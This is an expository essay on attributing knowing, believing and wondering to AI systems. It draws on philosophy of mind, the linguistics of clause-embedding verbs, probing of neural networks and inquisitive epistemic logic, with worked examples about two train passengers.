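# Attributing knowing, believing and wondering to AI systems

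## Knowing, believing and wondering, and what it takes to attribute them

Attributing an attitude to an AI system means describing it with a verb such as "know", "believe" or "wonder", as one would describe a person. Many such descriptions concern language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train these models to predict text, then usually train them further to act as assistants. Someone might say that an assistant knows the capital of France, believes a certain file exists, or wonders what the user means. Philosophers of mind ask what would make such sentences literally true, linguists study how the verbs behave, and AI researchers look inside the networks for states that might correspond to these attitudes.

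To say that the assistant knows the capital of France is to claim that it has the right answer, and not just by luck. Saying that it believes a file exists commits the speaker to less. The assistant can believe this after someone has deleted the file, and the belief then helps explain its failed attempt to open it. To say that the assistant wonders what the user means is to claim that the question is still open for it and that it is in some way concerned to answer it.

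People also use these verbs loosely. A programmer who says that a script "thinks" the disk is full may mean only that a variable has the wrong value. In a study covered by News From The States, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University found less humanising language about AI in news writing than they expected. Even writers who said that AI "learns" were not always treating it as a person, judging by the context. So the words alone do not show that a speaker means to attribute a mental state, and the philosophical question concerns the cases where the speaker does.

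### Attitudes and their contents

Philosophers call believing, wanting, hoping and the like *propositional attitudes*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), these are mental states that one can typically report in the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence. "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" has this form. Someone who fears or doubts the same thing has a different attitude with the same *content*. The content is the proposition that the sentence after "that" expresses, and it belongs to no particular language. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo believed the same thing as an English speaker today who believes that the earth moves, though he would have put it in Italian.

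Philosophers disagree about what a proposition is. On one view, it has parts, much as a sentence does. Robert Stalnaker defends another view, on which a proposition is a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. The proposition that it is raining is then the set of worlds in which it is raining. This view is convenient for formal work, but it has an awkward result in mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so they would be the same proposition, and anyone who believes one would have to believe the other.

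Identifying the content of an attitude does not tell us which attitude it is. If the world doesn't match the content, a belief is mistaken but a desire is only unsatisfied. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that represents an earthquake might believe one has occurred or might have one as its goal, and that anyone worried about safety needs to know which.

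The form "S A that P" suits believing better than wondering. The object of the assistant's wondering is a question, which a that-clause can't report. It is convenient to extend the term "propositional attitude" to include wondering and then distinguish two kinds. Knowing or believing that it is raining is an *information-directed* attitude, because its object is something the subject takes to be so. Wondering whether it is raining is an *issue-directed* attitude, where an issue is the content of a question.

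Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given moment. Chalmers gives the example of believing, while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. The person holds this belief *dispositionally*, meaning that it is inactive but the right prompt would bring it out. An *occurrent* attitude is active now, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Anyone would also immediately accept many propositions that nobody has ever considered. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. People who call this a *tacit* belief mean that one could easily derive it from what one already believes. This category makes evidence about machines harder to interpret, because a system that answers correctly may have stored the answer or worked it out on the spot.

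Belief also comes in degrees, called *credences*, which are expressed as numbers from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A traditional way to define these numbers is by betting. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credence that it is open is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise has an expected payout of 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so that is the most she should pay for it.

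Lottery cases suggest that belief is a distinct attitude from credence, rather than just a high enough degree of it. The holder of one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Not everyone shares this intuition, but if it is sound, measuring a machine's confidence would not by itself settle what the machine believes.

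### Truth, and a pattern in the grammar

Knowing something requires it to be true, while believing it does not. *On believing and hoping whether* (White 2021) gives a minimal pair: "Jo knows Bo left" implies that Bo left, but "Jo believes Bo left" does not. A claim that an assistant knows something is therefore partly a claim about the world outside the assistant. If France moved its capital to Lyon tonight, an assistant that nobody had updated would no longer know what the capital is. Nothing inside the assistant would have changed, so inspecting the network alone could not reveal that it had lost this knowledge.

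Truth is not sufficient either, since a lucky guess can be true. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Most accounts since Edmund Gettier's 1963 criticism amend that analysis but still treat knowledge as a kind of belief, though a few philosophers deny that it is one. The extra conditions may be less of an obstacle for machines than they seem. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that artificial systems can form beliefs by arbitrarily reliable methods, so if their beliefs can be justified at all, it is hard to see why some would not be knowledge. They think the most promising objection is that justification comes from how things consciously seem to the subject, and that machines have no such experiences. If they are right, most of the difficulty in attributing knowledge to a machine lies in attributing belief to it.

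Knowing *how* to do something may be separate from knowing *that* something is true. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to ride a bicycle from knowing that Seoul is the capital of Korea. Much of what people say AI systems know, such as how to fix a bug or write a sonnet, falls under knowing how.

The three verbs also differ in the clauses they accept. In the table a cross marks a sentence that speakers normally reject.

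| Verb | With a that-clause | With a question |
|---|---|---|
| know | The assistant knows that the file exists. | The assistant knows whether the file exists. |
| believe | The assistant believes that the file exists. | ✗ The assistant believes whether the file exists. |
| wonder | ✗ The assistant wonders that the file exists. | The assistant wonders whether the file exists. |

Linguists call verbs like "know" responsive, since they take both "that" clauses and embedded questions. Verbs like "believe", which take only "that" clauses, are anti-rogative, and verbs like "wonder", which take only embedded questions, are rogative. *Picky predicates* (Theiler, Roelofsen and Aloni, 2019) treats this pattern as a long-standing puzzle. The pattern suggests that believing relates a subject to information, wondering relates a subject to a question, and knowing can do either. An assistant that knows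 whether a file exists has the answer, be it yes or no, and a speaker can report that the assistant knows without having the answer herself.

The pattern has exceptions. Theiler and colleagues concede that "You won't believe who won!" is good English, and note that "believe" in such sentences takes on the truth requirement of "know". White found many more exceptions in two large collections of English text, among them "We can choose to believe whether the word of God is true" and a report of a flight attendant who "tried to think whether she had covered everything". Linguists also disagree about why the pattern holds where it does. Theiler and colleagues derive the restriction on "believe" from the fact that people who hear "Mary does not believe that Ann left" usually conclude that Mary believes Ann did not leave. If that explanation held generally, verbs that allow this inference should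 sound wrong with questions. White compared ratings of the two properties across a large set of English verbs and found a weak positive correlation of 0.22, where the explanation predicts a negative one.

Other facts about English also count against inferring the structure of minds from its grammar. "Be curious" accepts only questions, while "be of interest", which has a similar meaning, also accepts that-clauses. "Be certain" accepts both kinds of clause, just like "know", but a person can be certain who left and be wrong.

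A difference remains that does not depend on grammar. The belief that the file exists is true or false. Wondering whether the file exists is neither. Researchers who test a machine for knowledge or belief can compare its answers, or its internal states, with the facts, and for wondering that comparison is not available. (Inquisitive semantics, the formal theory in which Theiler and colleagues work, describes statements and questions in the same terms, which makes it easier to say exactly how the two kinds of attitude are related.)

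### Three theories of what an attitude is

Whether a machine can have a belief depends on what it takes to have one. Representationalists hold that it takes an internal representation with the right content, playing the right role. Jerry Fodor, the most influential of them, thought of these representations as sentences in an inner language of thought. A representation that someone uses in reasoning and in choosing means to ends is a belief, while one with the same content in a different role might be a desire. Fred Dretske did without inner sentences and explained representation by what an internal state has the function of indicating. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from the oxygen-rich water that poisons them. Dretske held that the magnets represent something but that the bacteria have no full-fledged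 beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems acquired partly through learning. A representationalist will want evidence from inside a machine, because some other process might have produced its correct answers. Representationalism has more difficulty explaining beliefs that nothing explicitly encodes. Daniel Dennett, for example, described a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no part of the program states that policy.

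Dispositionalism is the view that believing something consists in being disposed to act, and perhaps also to think and feel, in certain ways. The dispositions include agreeing when asked, showing surprise if the thing turns out false, drawing its consequences and relying on it in one's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. The evidence about a machine's beliefs would then be its behaviour over a wide range of situations, including some it has not yet faced, and its internal workings would matter only so far as they help predict that behaviour. But a Muscovite who silently condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 might have acted exactly like a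 supporter. Eric Schwitzgebel and other liberal dispositionalists therefore count private thoughts and feelings among the relevant dispositions, which distinguishes the Muscovite from a supporter but makes machines harder to judge. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read him, Schwitzgebel would class a machine that had the behaviour and the reasoning but no conscious experience as a borderline believer.

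Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask how an observer could interpret it. Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply physics, as with the path of a diver, or assume that the parts work as they should, as when one predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. One can also take the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to the thing and assuming that it acts rationally in light of them. When Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of all these actions, and on Dennett's view, having the belief is just a matter of fitting such a pattern. The test for a machine is therefore whether attributing a belief to it predicts its behaviour more simply or more accurately than describing its workings does. A thermometer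 fails this test because an engineering description does just as well. A sophisticated chess computer might pass, and Dennett accepts that it would then have beliefs. He also accepts that two incompatible sets of beliefs may sometimes predict a subject's behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which set the subject really has.

The theories occasionally agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each inhabitant has a memory made up of English sentences that record what it has observed and what it wants. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the town inviting everybody and collecting suggestions. Its behaviour fits the relevant belief and desire, would be hard for an observer to explain without them, and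 is partly caused by sentences with the right contents, stored in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs according to nearly every theory. The example depends heavily on the file, however. Without it, only the language model remains, with no list of sentences for anyone to read, and philosophers are sharply divided over whether the model has beliefs.

Chalmers proposes to avoid part of that dispute by speaking of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind. In this sense, a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. The proposal lets researchers proceed, but it makes a positive result less significant, because showing that a model "believes" something in the thermostat's sense would leave open whether it believes anything as a person does.

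### What researchers can examine in a network

Testing a representationalist claim about a language model requires some knowledge of how the model is built. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its *weight*. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over millions or billions of examples, so that the network does better at some task. For a language model, the initial task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign its highest probability to "be".

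That probability is about which piece of text comes next, so it is not yet a credence. "Paris" may be a likely next word in a joke or a quotation as well as in a statement of fact.

The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Each layer has a list of them for each position in the text. In a transformer, the design that most language models use, each layer updates these lists using the surrounding words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where this process lets a model connect "it" with "class". Because weights persist from one input to the next and activations do not, Chalmers locates a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations.

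Researchers can't read a list of activations by eye, so they train a *probe*, a classifier much simpler than the network, which takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text that produced them. If the probe predicts well on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations, disturb as little else as they can, and see what happens to the output.

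### When an internal state represents something

According to Millière and Buckner, philosophical theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state represents a feature only if it reliably carries information about that feature and the system uses that information in its further processing and behaviour. Probes correspond to the first condition and interventions to the second. A state that meets only the first condition may be a by-product, like the heat of an engine.

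A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose that flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain and that bees sometimes cause it too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers usually respond by appealing to the state's function. On this view, the state represents flies because evolution selected it for its role in dealing with flies, and it misrepresents when a bee triggers it. In a neural network, training can play the role that evolution plays in the frog. Chalmers holds that any theory of content must allow for error, but doubts that the possibility of error helps determine what a given state is about.

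Millière and Buckner illustrate this approach with subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The hypothesis is that the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural. To check whether the model's activations carry this information, researchers train a probe on activations from sentences whose subjects they have labelled as singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. To check whether the model uses the information, they remove what the activations encode about grammatical number and leave the rest alone. If the model then makes agreement errors it didn't make before, it was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 and found that erasing number information impaired agreement.

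To test for error, researchers can start with a case where the subject is singular but the model produces a plural verb. The model may have represented the number correctly and gone wrong later, or it may have represented the number incorrectly from the start. To find out which, researchers can apply the probe. If it classifies the activations as plural, they can shift those activations towards values it would classify as singular and run the model again. If the verb is now singular, there is reason to think that the model misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the mistake. Millière and Buckner call this evidence defeasible and insist that it means little without a theory of what the state is *supposed* to track. Such a theory is easy to find here, because training a network to predict the next word strongly favours keeping track of grammatical number.

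The belief that a file exists is much harder to attribute to a model, because training on text prediction rewards getting words right, and files are not words. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can fill this gap when developers reward factually accurate outputs and so select internal states for tracking facts. This seems reasonable, but it makes what a model represents depend on how its developers trained it, which a probe does not reveal.

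Even complete success with grammatical number would not establish belief. The state that distinguishes "keys" from "key" might only determine verb forms, while a representationalist expects a belief to be available for inference and planning. In that respect, the model might be like the bacteria with their magnets. Researchers would need a different standard for identifying wondering. The probe in the example distinguishes two values and can be checked against a fact, but a state directed at the question of whether the subject is plural would have neither value and could not be wrong about the subject's number.

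## A logic that separates what an agent knows from what it wonders

Someone who wonders whether a platform has changed is not thereby right or wrong about anything, so a list of what she knows and what she is mistaken about leaves out her wondering. Epistemic logic, the standard formal theory of knowledge, does not represent wondering. It describes an agent by her *information state*, the set of possible worlds she has not ruled out. She knows that the train is late if it is late in every world in the set.

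Suppose two passengers, Dana and Eli, are waiting for a train. Both know that it is late, and neither knows whether its platform has changed. Dana is happy to follow the crowd, while Eli wants to find out. Their information states are the same, so epistemic logic gives the same description of both. It can express that a passenger knows *whether* the platform has changed, since this amounts to knowing that it has or knowing that it hasn't. But wondering requires more than lacking this knowledge, because Dana lacks it too and does not wonder.

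What an agent wonders depends partly on what she knows, and a theory of wondering should show how. In *Inquisitive Semantics*, Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen point out that we would miss this dependence if we left wondering as an unanalysed relation between agents and questions, as linguists mostly have. For example, if Alice wonders who the culprit is, and knows that it is Bob or Charlie, it follows that she wonders whether it is Bob or Charlie. Both premises are needed for this conclusion.

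### Issues

These three linguists and logicians present inquisitive semantics, a theory that starts from the meaning of questions. In this theory, the content of a question is an *issue*, specified by listing the information states that would resolve the question. Gottlob Frege thought instead that "Is Bill coming?" and "Bill is coming" have the same content and differ only in whether the speaker is asking or asserting. His view wrongly implies that "John knows that Bill is coming" and "John knows whether Bill is coming" mean the same, since they differ only in the embedded clause.

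Four worlds are enough to model the two passengers, one for each combination of truth values for p (the train is late) and q (the platform has changed). The worlds are 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit is 1 if p is true and the second is 1 if q is true. In world 10, for example, the train is late and leaves from its usual platform.

The state {11, 01} resolves the question whether q, because q is true in both of its worlds. The state {10, 00} resolves it too, because q is false in both. If a state resolves a question, so does every subset of that state, since ruling out more worlds cannot reopen the question. An issue is therefore a non-empty set of information states that is closed under subsets, meaning that it contains every subset of each of its members. The smallest subset is the empty set, ∅, which represents inconsistent information and by convention resolves every question.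 The issue whether q has seven members: {11, 01}, {10, 00}, {11}, {01}, {10}, {00} and ∅. A shorter notation lists only the largest members and adds an arrow to stand for their subsets: {{11, 01}, {10, 00}}↓.

Older theories took a question's meaning to be its possible answers. Ciardelli and colleagues object that nobody has a clear idea of what counts as a possible answer. If someone asks for Alice's phone number, one can truthfully reply that it starts with a certain digit, or that it is Bob's number with a different last digit, and it is unclear whether either reply counts. It is easier to judge whether a reply resolves the question, by considering whether a person with only that information would know what Alice's number is or could still wonder about it. Since this test depends on ordinary judgements about knowing and wondering, the theory can organise those judgements but cannot independently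 check them.

Statements have the same kind of content as questions. A state *supports* a statement if the statement is true in every world in the state, and it supports a question if it resolves the question. The content of the statement q is therefore {{11, 01}}↓, which has one largest member, while the content of the question whether q has two.

### The inquisitive state

*Inquisitive dynamic epistemic logic* (2015) combined this account of questions with epistemic logic. In the static part of the system, inquisitive epistemic logic, each agent has an *inquisitive state* Σ(w) at each world w, which is the set of information states that would resolve all the issues she has there. This set is itself an issue, in effect one large question that combines all her smaller ones.

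Σ(w) also determines what she knows. Her information state, σ(w), is the union of Σ(w), the set of all worlds that appear in any of its members. This assumes that inquiry only adds information, so a state that resolves her issues never contains a world she has already ruled out. It also assumes that she has whatever information her questions take for granted. For example, wondering what Alice's dog is called requires having the information that Alice has a dog.

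Σ(w) can be read as the set of states that the agent wants to be in, but Ciardelli and colleagues warn against taking this reading too far, because the agent may find the answers to her questions unpleasant. For example, Eli wants to know about the platform but would rather not hear that he has to run.

Logicians usually add two conditions. *Factivity* requires that the agent never rule out the actual world (w is in σ(w)), so everything she knows is true. *Introspection* requires that her inquisitive state be the same in every world she considers possible (Σ(v) = Σ(w) for every v in σ(w)), so she is always certain what she knows and what her issues are.

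The logic has three operators for attitudes. In these clauses, φ may be a statement or a question:

- The agent knows φ at w if σ(w) supports φ.
- The agent entertains φ at w if every state in Σ(w) supports φ.
- The agent wonders about φ at w if she entertains φ and does not know φ.

The logicians use "entertain" as a technical term, not as an analysis of the English verb. An agent entertains a question if resolving all her issues would also resolve that question. This is trivially true if she already knows the answer, and the definition of wondering excludes that case.

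### Checking the clauses for the two passengers

Let the actual world be 11, so the train is late and the platform has changed. Dana has no open issues, so the information she already has resolves everything she wants resolved. Her inquisitive state is

Σ(11) = {{11, 10}}↓ = {{11, 10}, {11}, {10}, ∅}.

Eli's issues remain open until he learns about the platform. His inquisitive state is

Σ(11) = {{11}, {10}}↓ = {{11}, {10}, ∅}.

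Both unions are {11, 10}, so the passengers have the same information. Factivity holds because 11 is in that set. Giving each passenger the same inquisitive state at world 10 as at world 11 satisfies introspection.

| Clause | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that p | Yes: p is true in both 11 and 10 | Yes, for the same reason |
| Knows whether q | No: q is true in 11 and false in 10 | No, for the same reason |
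| Entertains whether q | No: {11, 10} is in her inquisitive state and does not resolve the question | Yes: {11}, {10} and ∅ all resolve it |
| Wonders whether q | No: she does not entertain it | Yes: he entertains it and does not know the answer |
| Wonders whether p | No: she knows the answer | No: he knows the answer |

The two inquisitive states differ in a single member, {11, 10}, the state both passengers are actually in. It belongs to Dana's inquisitive state but not Eli's because its information resolves all of her questions but not all of his. Ciardelli and Roelofsen observe in *Inquisitive epistemic logic* that removing the issues from a model leaves an ordinary epistemic model, in which every sentence of standard epistemic logic keeps its truth value. If Dana and Eli also have the same information in worlds 01 and 00, removing the issues makes them indistinguishable, so no sentence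 of standard epistemic logic could define wondering whether q.

An agent can also be partly interested in a topic. Ciardelli and colleagues describe an agent called Charlie who has no information and whose inquisitive state is {{11, 10, 01}, {00}}↓. At the station, he would wonder only whether anything has gone wrong. Learning that the train is late or the platform has changed would satisfy him, even if he never found out which. So he neither knows nor wonders whether the train is late.

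The clauses also explain the inference about the culprit. If Alice wonders who did it, every state that resolves her issues identifies the culprit. If she also knows that it was Bob or Charlie, each of those states must either identify Bob or identify Charlie, except the empty state, which resolves every issue. She does not yet know which, so she wonders whether it was Bob or Charlie.

### Why nobody wonders that the train is late

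Under these clauses, an agent never wonders about a plain statement α. Wondering about α requires entertaining it without knowing it. Suppose an agent entertains α at w. Then every state in Σ(w) supports α, so α is true in every world in those states. The union of those states is σ(w), so σ(w) also supports α, and the agent knows α.

The argument fails for questions because two states can resolve the same question differently. Eli's states {11} and {10} each settle whether q, one with "yes" and the other with "no", but their union leaves it open.

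Ciardelli and colleagues use this result to explain why English speakers reject "Alice wonders that Bob is coming". But contradictions are usually grammatical, and so are sentences that cannot be false, such as "Every tree is a tree". Theiler and colleagues therefore adopt the linguist Jon Gajewski's proposal that a sentence is ungrammatical if it is trivial, meaning always true or always false, whatever content words one puts in it. "Every tree is a tree" passes this test because replacing its content words gives "every P is a Q", which may be false. "There is every tall tree" remains trivial whatever replaces "tall tree", and speakers reject it as ungrammatical. "Wonder that" is also ruled out, because the contradiction arises whatever statement follows it.

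Their explanation for "believe" also relies on triviality, but here the problem is that "Mary believes whether Ann left" is trivially true. They assume that "Mary believes that Ann left" presupposes that Mary has an opinion, meaning that she believes either that Ann left or that Ann did not. With "whether", the sentence presupposes that Mary's beliefs either resolve the question or rule out every way of resolving it. Consistent beliefs cannot rule out both answers, because in every world either Ann left or she didn't. The sentence therefore presupposes only that Mary's beliefs resolve the question. It also asserts this, so it is true whenever its presupposition is. "Be certain" has no such presupposition, which is why it can take both kinds of clause.

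Alternatively, one could assume that "know" applies only to propositions and that some rule turns embedded questions into propositions. Uegaki objects in *Inquisitive Knowledge Attribution and the Gettier Problem* that such a general rule would also allow questions after "believe".

The explanation for "believe" does not fit all actual usage. Its defenders can say that "believe whether" is possible where the presupposition of having an opinion is absent, but White found an example in which the opinion was explicit. A former prosecutor had said that he believed officials in Washington were protecting a company. A commentator replied that "believing whether" they had such a policy was not the same as proving it. White, a native speaker, finds the commentator's sentence perfectly acceptable in context.

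The explanation for "wonder" has its own problem with sentences that mix a that-clause and a whether-clause, such as "Eli wonders that the train is late and whether the platform has changed". Every state in Eli's inquisitive state supports both parts, and his information state does not support the second. By the logic's clause for "wonder", the sentence is therefore true and means that Eli knows the first part and wonders about the second. But English speakers reject it. Theiler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and fix it for "believe" by slightly changing the presupposition. The old and new versions make the same predictions about every that-clause, so only sentences that speakers reject could distinguish them, and those sentences have no meanings to compare. Theiler and colleagues point out that this limits every attempt to explain ungrammaticality by meaning.

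None of this affects the theorem that nobody wonders about a plain statement, because the theorem follows from the definitions. The further claim that the theorem explains English grammar is doubtful.

### What the model idealises

If introspection holds, an agent who wonders about something always knows that she does. Eli wonders whether q at world 11, and he has the same inquisitive state at world 10, so he wonders whether q in every world he considers possible. By the clause for knowing, he knows that he wonders. Dana likewise knows that she does not. People, however, can take a while to notice what has been bothering them. It would be a mistake to build introspection into a study of machines, because it would imply that a system with an issue always knows about the issue, which needs to be investigated. *On the expressive power of inquisitive epistemic logic* (2023) describes the condition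 as usual, but Ciardelli and colleagues treat it as optional, and none of the three clauses depends on it.

Factivity also restricts the logic to agents whose issues can all be truthfully resolved, because the actual world always belongs to some state in Σ(w). But an assistant might mistakenly think that a folder contains two drafts and wonder which of them the user means. Describing this assistant requires a version of the logic that allows false beliefs. Ciardelli and Roelofsen have developed one in which agents can revise or retract their beliefs.

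Roelofsen and Uegaki argue in *The distributive ignorance puzzle* that the clause for wondering is too weak. In one example, John is waiting for his students Ann, Bill and Carol to arrive at a lab meeting. Someone knocks, and he knows it isn't Carol, because she has just emailed to say she will be late. The logic makes the sentence "John wonders whether Ann, Bill or Carol arrived" true, because he doesn't know the answer and any state that resolves his issues settles that Ann arrived or settles that Bill did. Speakers judge the sentence false, apparently because he has already ruled out Carol.

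Perhaps the sentence is true but misleading, since a speaker could have left Carol out. Roelofsen and Uegaki reply with a case of five detectives, one of whom has ruled out Carol while the others know nothing yet. Speakers accept that exactly four detectives are wondering whether it was Ann, Bill or Carol. According to the logic, all five are wondering, so the claim that exactly four are is false, and a further implication cannot make a false sentence true. Roelofsen and Uegaki conclude that the meaning of "wonder" itself requires each of the alternatives to be open. This seems right, and it makes no difference to Dana and Eli, because an agent who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question has ruled out neither answer.

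### Questions an agent has never considered

A more serious difficulty is that, in this logic, an agent who entertains a question also entertains every question that answering it would settle. For example, an agent who entertains the question of who the murderer is must also entertain whether the chauffeur is the murderer, and she wonders about that too unless she already knows the answer. Teague argues in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes* that real inquirers are not like this.

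One of Teague's cases adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker. In 1700, William III of England believed that his country could avoid a war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war, but it would be strange to say that he believed it could avoid a nuclear war. Some philosophers reply that people believe things only as answers to particular questions, and that William had no question about nuclear weapons. Teague asks them to imagine William wondering which kinds of war England could avoid. A complete answer would cover nuclear war, so the logic implies that he was wondering about nuclear war too.

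One reply is to limit an agent's questions to those she has the concepts to consider. William wondered only about the kinds of war he could think of, such as land wars and naval wars. This reply accounts for William, but not for Teague's absent-minded detective, who is wondering who committed a murder at a manor and has begun to concentrate on the butler. She considered the chauffeur briefly at the start but has since overlooked him, so she fails to notice that the evidence against him is stronger. She has every concept she needs, but she is not wondering whether the chauffeur did it. The same thing happens in the game Twenty Questions, where every player wonders what the opponent is thinking of and the difficulty is coming up with useful smaller questions.

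Teague considers two narrower readings of what the detective is wondering, and both face problems. On the first, she is wondering only whether it was the butler, the cook or someone else. In his short dialogue, a sergeant tells her that the butler and the cook both have alibis. That would settle the narrow question, with the answer "someone else", yet she can sensibly reply that she is still wondering who did it. On the second, she is wondering about the full question, but relative to a limited set of possibilities that does not include the chauffeur. She would respond to evidence against the chauffeur if she came across it, so it is hard to see why the set should exclude him. Saying that it excludes him because she isn't wondering about him would assume what the proposal was meant to explain.

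Teague also discusses giving questions more internal structure, so that two questions could differ even when the same information resolves both. Arithmetic provides an independent reason to do so, because treating contents as sets of worlds causes the same trouble for questions as for propositions. A child may know what five plus three is without knowing what number plus three makes eight, but every information state resolves both questions, so the logic cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, every agent in the logic knows whether 7,919 is prime and none can wonder about it, so the logic cannot describe mathematical curiosity. Structured questions might solve that problem, but Teague doubts that they would explain the detective, who is sensitive to the question about the chauffeur in one way but not in another.

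Finally, Teague tentatively suggests that wondering may be an occurrent attitude, while believing and knowing are dispositional. This is promising, because closure is a problem only if the clauses describe what an agent is actively thinking about. They work better as a description of what would settle her questions. Teague grants that learning of the chauffeur's guilt would resolve what the detective is wondering about, and on this reading the logic implies nothing more. But the operator then no longer captures wondering in the active sense, in which the detective has turned to the butler and forgotten the chauffeur.

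Closure might instead be a norm, so that the detective *ought* to wonder about the chauffeur. *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (Whitcomb and Millson, 2023) develops a framework with norms that require people to have certain inquiring attitudes, whereas earlier work had considered only norms that prohibit them. Full closure would be far too demanding as a norm, however, because it would require anyone investigating a murder to wonder, one by one, about every person in the country.

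### Applying the logic to a machine

Suppose a station app queries the operator's server every ten seconds until a reply settles whether the platform has changed. If one assigns the app Eli's inquisitive state, it satisfies the clause for wondering. One could also assign Dana's state to a display that shows the delay and never queries anything. The definitions permit both assignments because the logic takes inquisitive states as given. It specifies how knowing and wondering differ but doesn't determine which physical systems know or wonder.

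The theories of attitudes disagree about what would justify such an assignment. For an interpretationist like Dennett, the app fails for the same reason the thermometer did, since a description of the polling loop predicts its behaviour just as well. A representationalist would look for an internal state that stands for the question and guides the search. If wondering also requires a desire to improve one's grasp of the question, as Teague argues in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, the app would need that desire too.

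Whichever theory is correct, testing what a system knows about p and q could not show whether it is like Dana or like Eli, because the two have the same information about the train. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to hold that information fixed and find out what further information, if any, would end the system's inquiry.

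## Whether wondering is an attitude of its own or a desire to know

Eli, the passenger waiting for his train, wonders whether its platform has changed. The logic represents his wondering by the information that would settle his question, which leaves open what kind of mental state he is in. He might have an attitude toward the question itself, as a believer has an attitude toward a proposition. Or he might have an ordinary desire, whose object is the proposition that he comes to know whether the platform has changed. Teague notes in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* that Ciardelli and Roelofsen informally describe wondering as wanting to know.

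If wondering is a desire to know, attitudes to questions are just desires of a particular sort, and anyone who wonders may need to be able to think about her own knowledge. If wondering is instead a separate attitude held directly toward a question, a creature might wonder without ever thinking about what it knows.

Much of this debate concerns curiosity, which some philosophers treat as more or less the same thing as wondering. But a person can be curious about something without wondering about it. In *Wondering on and with Purpose*, Drucker (2022) imagines someone rushing to submit students' grades who notices a gash on a friend's hand. She is curious how it happened but has no time to wonder about it.

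### Questions as the objects of attitudes

In *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013), Jane Friedman argues that people can have attitudes to questions just as directly as they can believe or doubt propositions. She counts wondering and curiosity among these attitudes and denies that they reduce to attitudes towards propositions. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, calls this view interrogativism. Its opponents accept that wondering is connected to a question, but they think beliefs and desires about one's own knowledge are enough to explain the connection.

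Friedman points out that a person who is thinking about something else may want to know how the universe began without wondering about it at that moment. So wanting to know is not sufficient for wondering, though it might still be necessary.

She also argues that it isn't necessary. The question of what caused the Big Bang is like a proposition with a gap in it: "x caused the Big Bang". To think of a complete answer, one has to fill the gap with a possible cause, which may take concepts one lacks. Grasping the question takes only the concepts already in it. Someone could therefore wonder what caused the Big Bang without being able to think of any possible answer, and so without having beliefs or desires about any of the answers.

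Teague replies that such a person could at least think of partial answers, for instance that the cause was something compatible with what she already knows. Otherwise it would be unclear what she was doing when she wondered. Teague also describes Aristotle wondering about the first cause of the cosmos. If someone explained modern cosmology to him, he would presumably accept a quantum fluctuation as a possible answer to the question he had been asking. Teague infers that Aristotle had a desire that went beyond his concepts. But Friedman can explain the case without the desire. On her view, the object of Aristotle's wondering was the question, which had that possible answer whether or not he could think of it.

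### A desire to know, for its own sake

Haziza holds that curiosity is a desire to know. Like other desires, it motivates people to act, varies in strength, and can be frustrated or satisfied. He also argues that only knowledge satisfies it. Someone who has a justified, true belief that her lottery ticket lost, but doesn't know that it did, can coherently say that she is still curious whether it won.

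Haziza refines the simple form of this view to meet two counterexamples. A person who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. Haziza therefore requires the desire to be intrinsic, a desire to know for the sake of knowing. People can also want to keep the knowledge they have, but nobody is curious about what they already know, so the desire must be to *come to* know.

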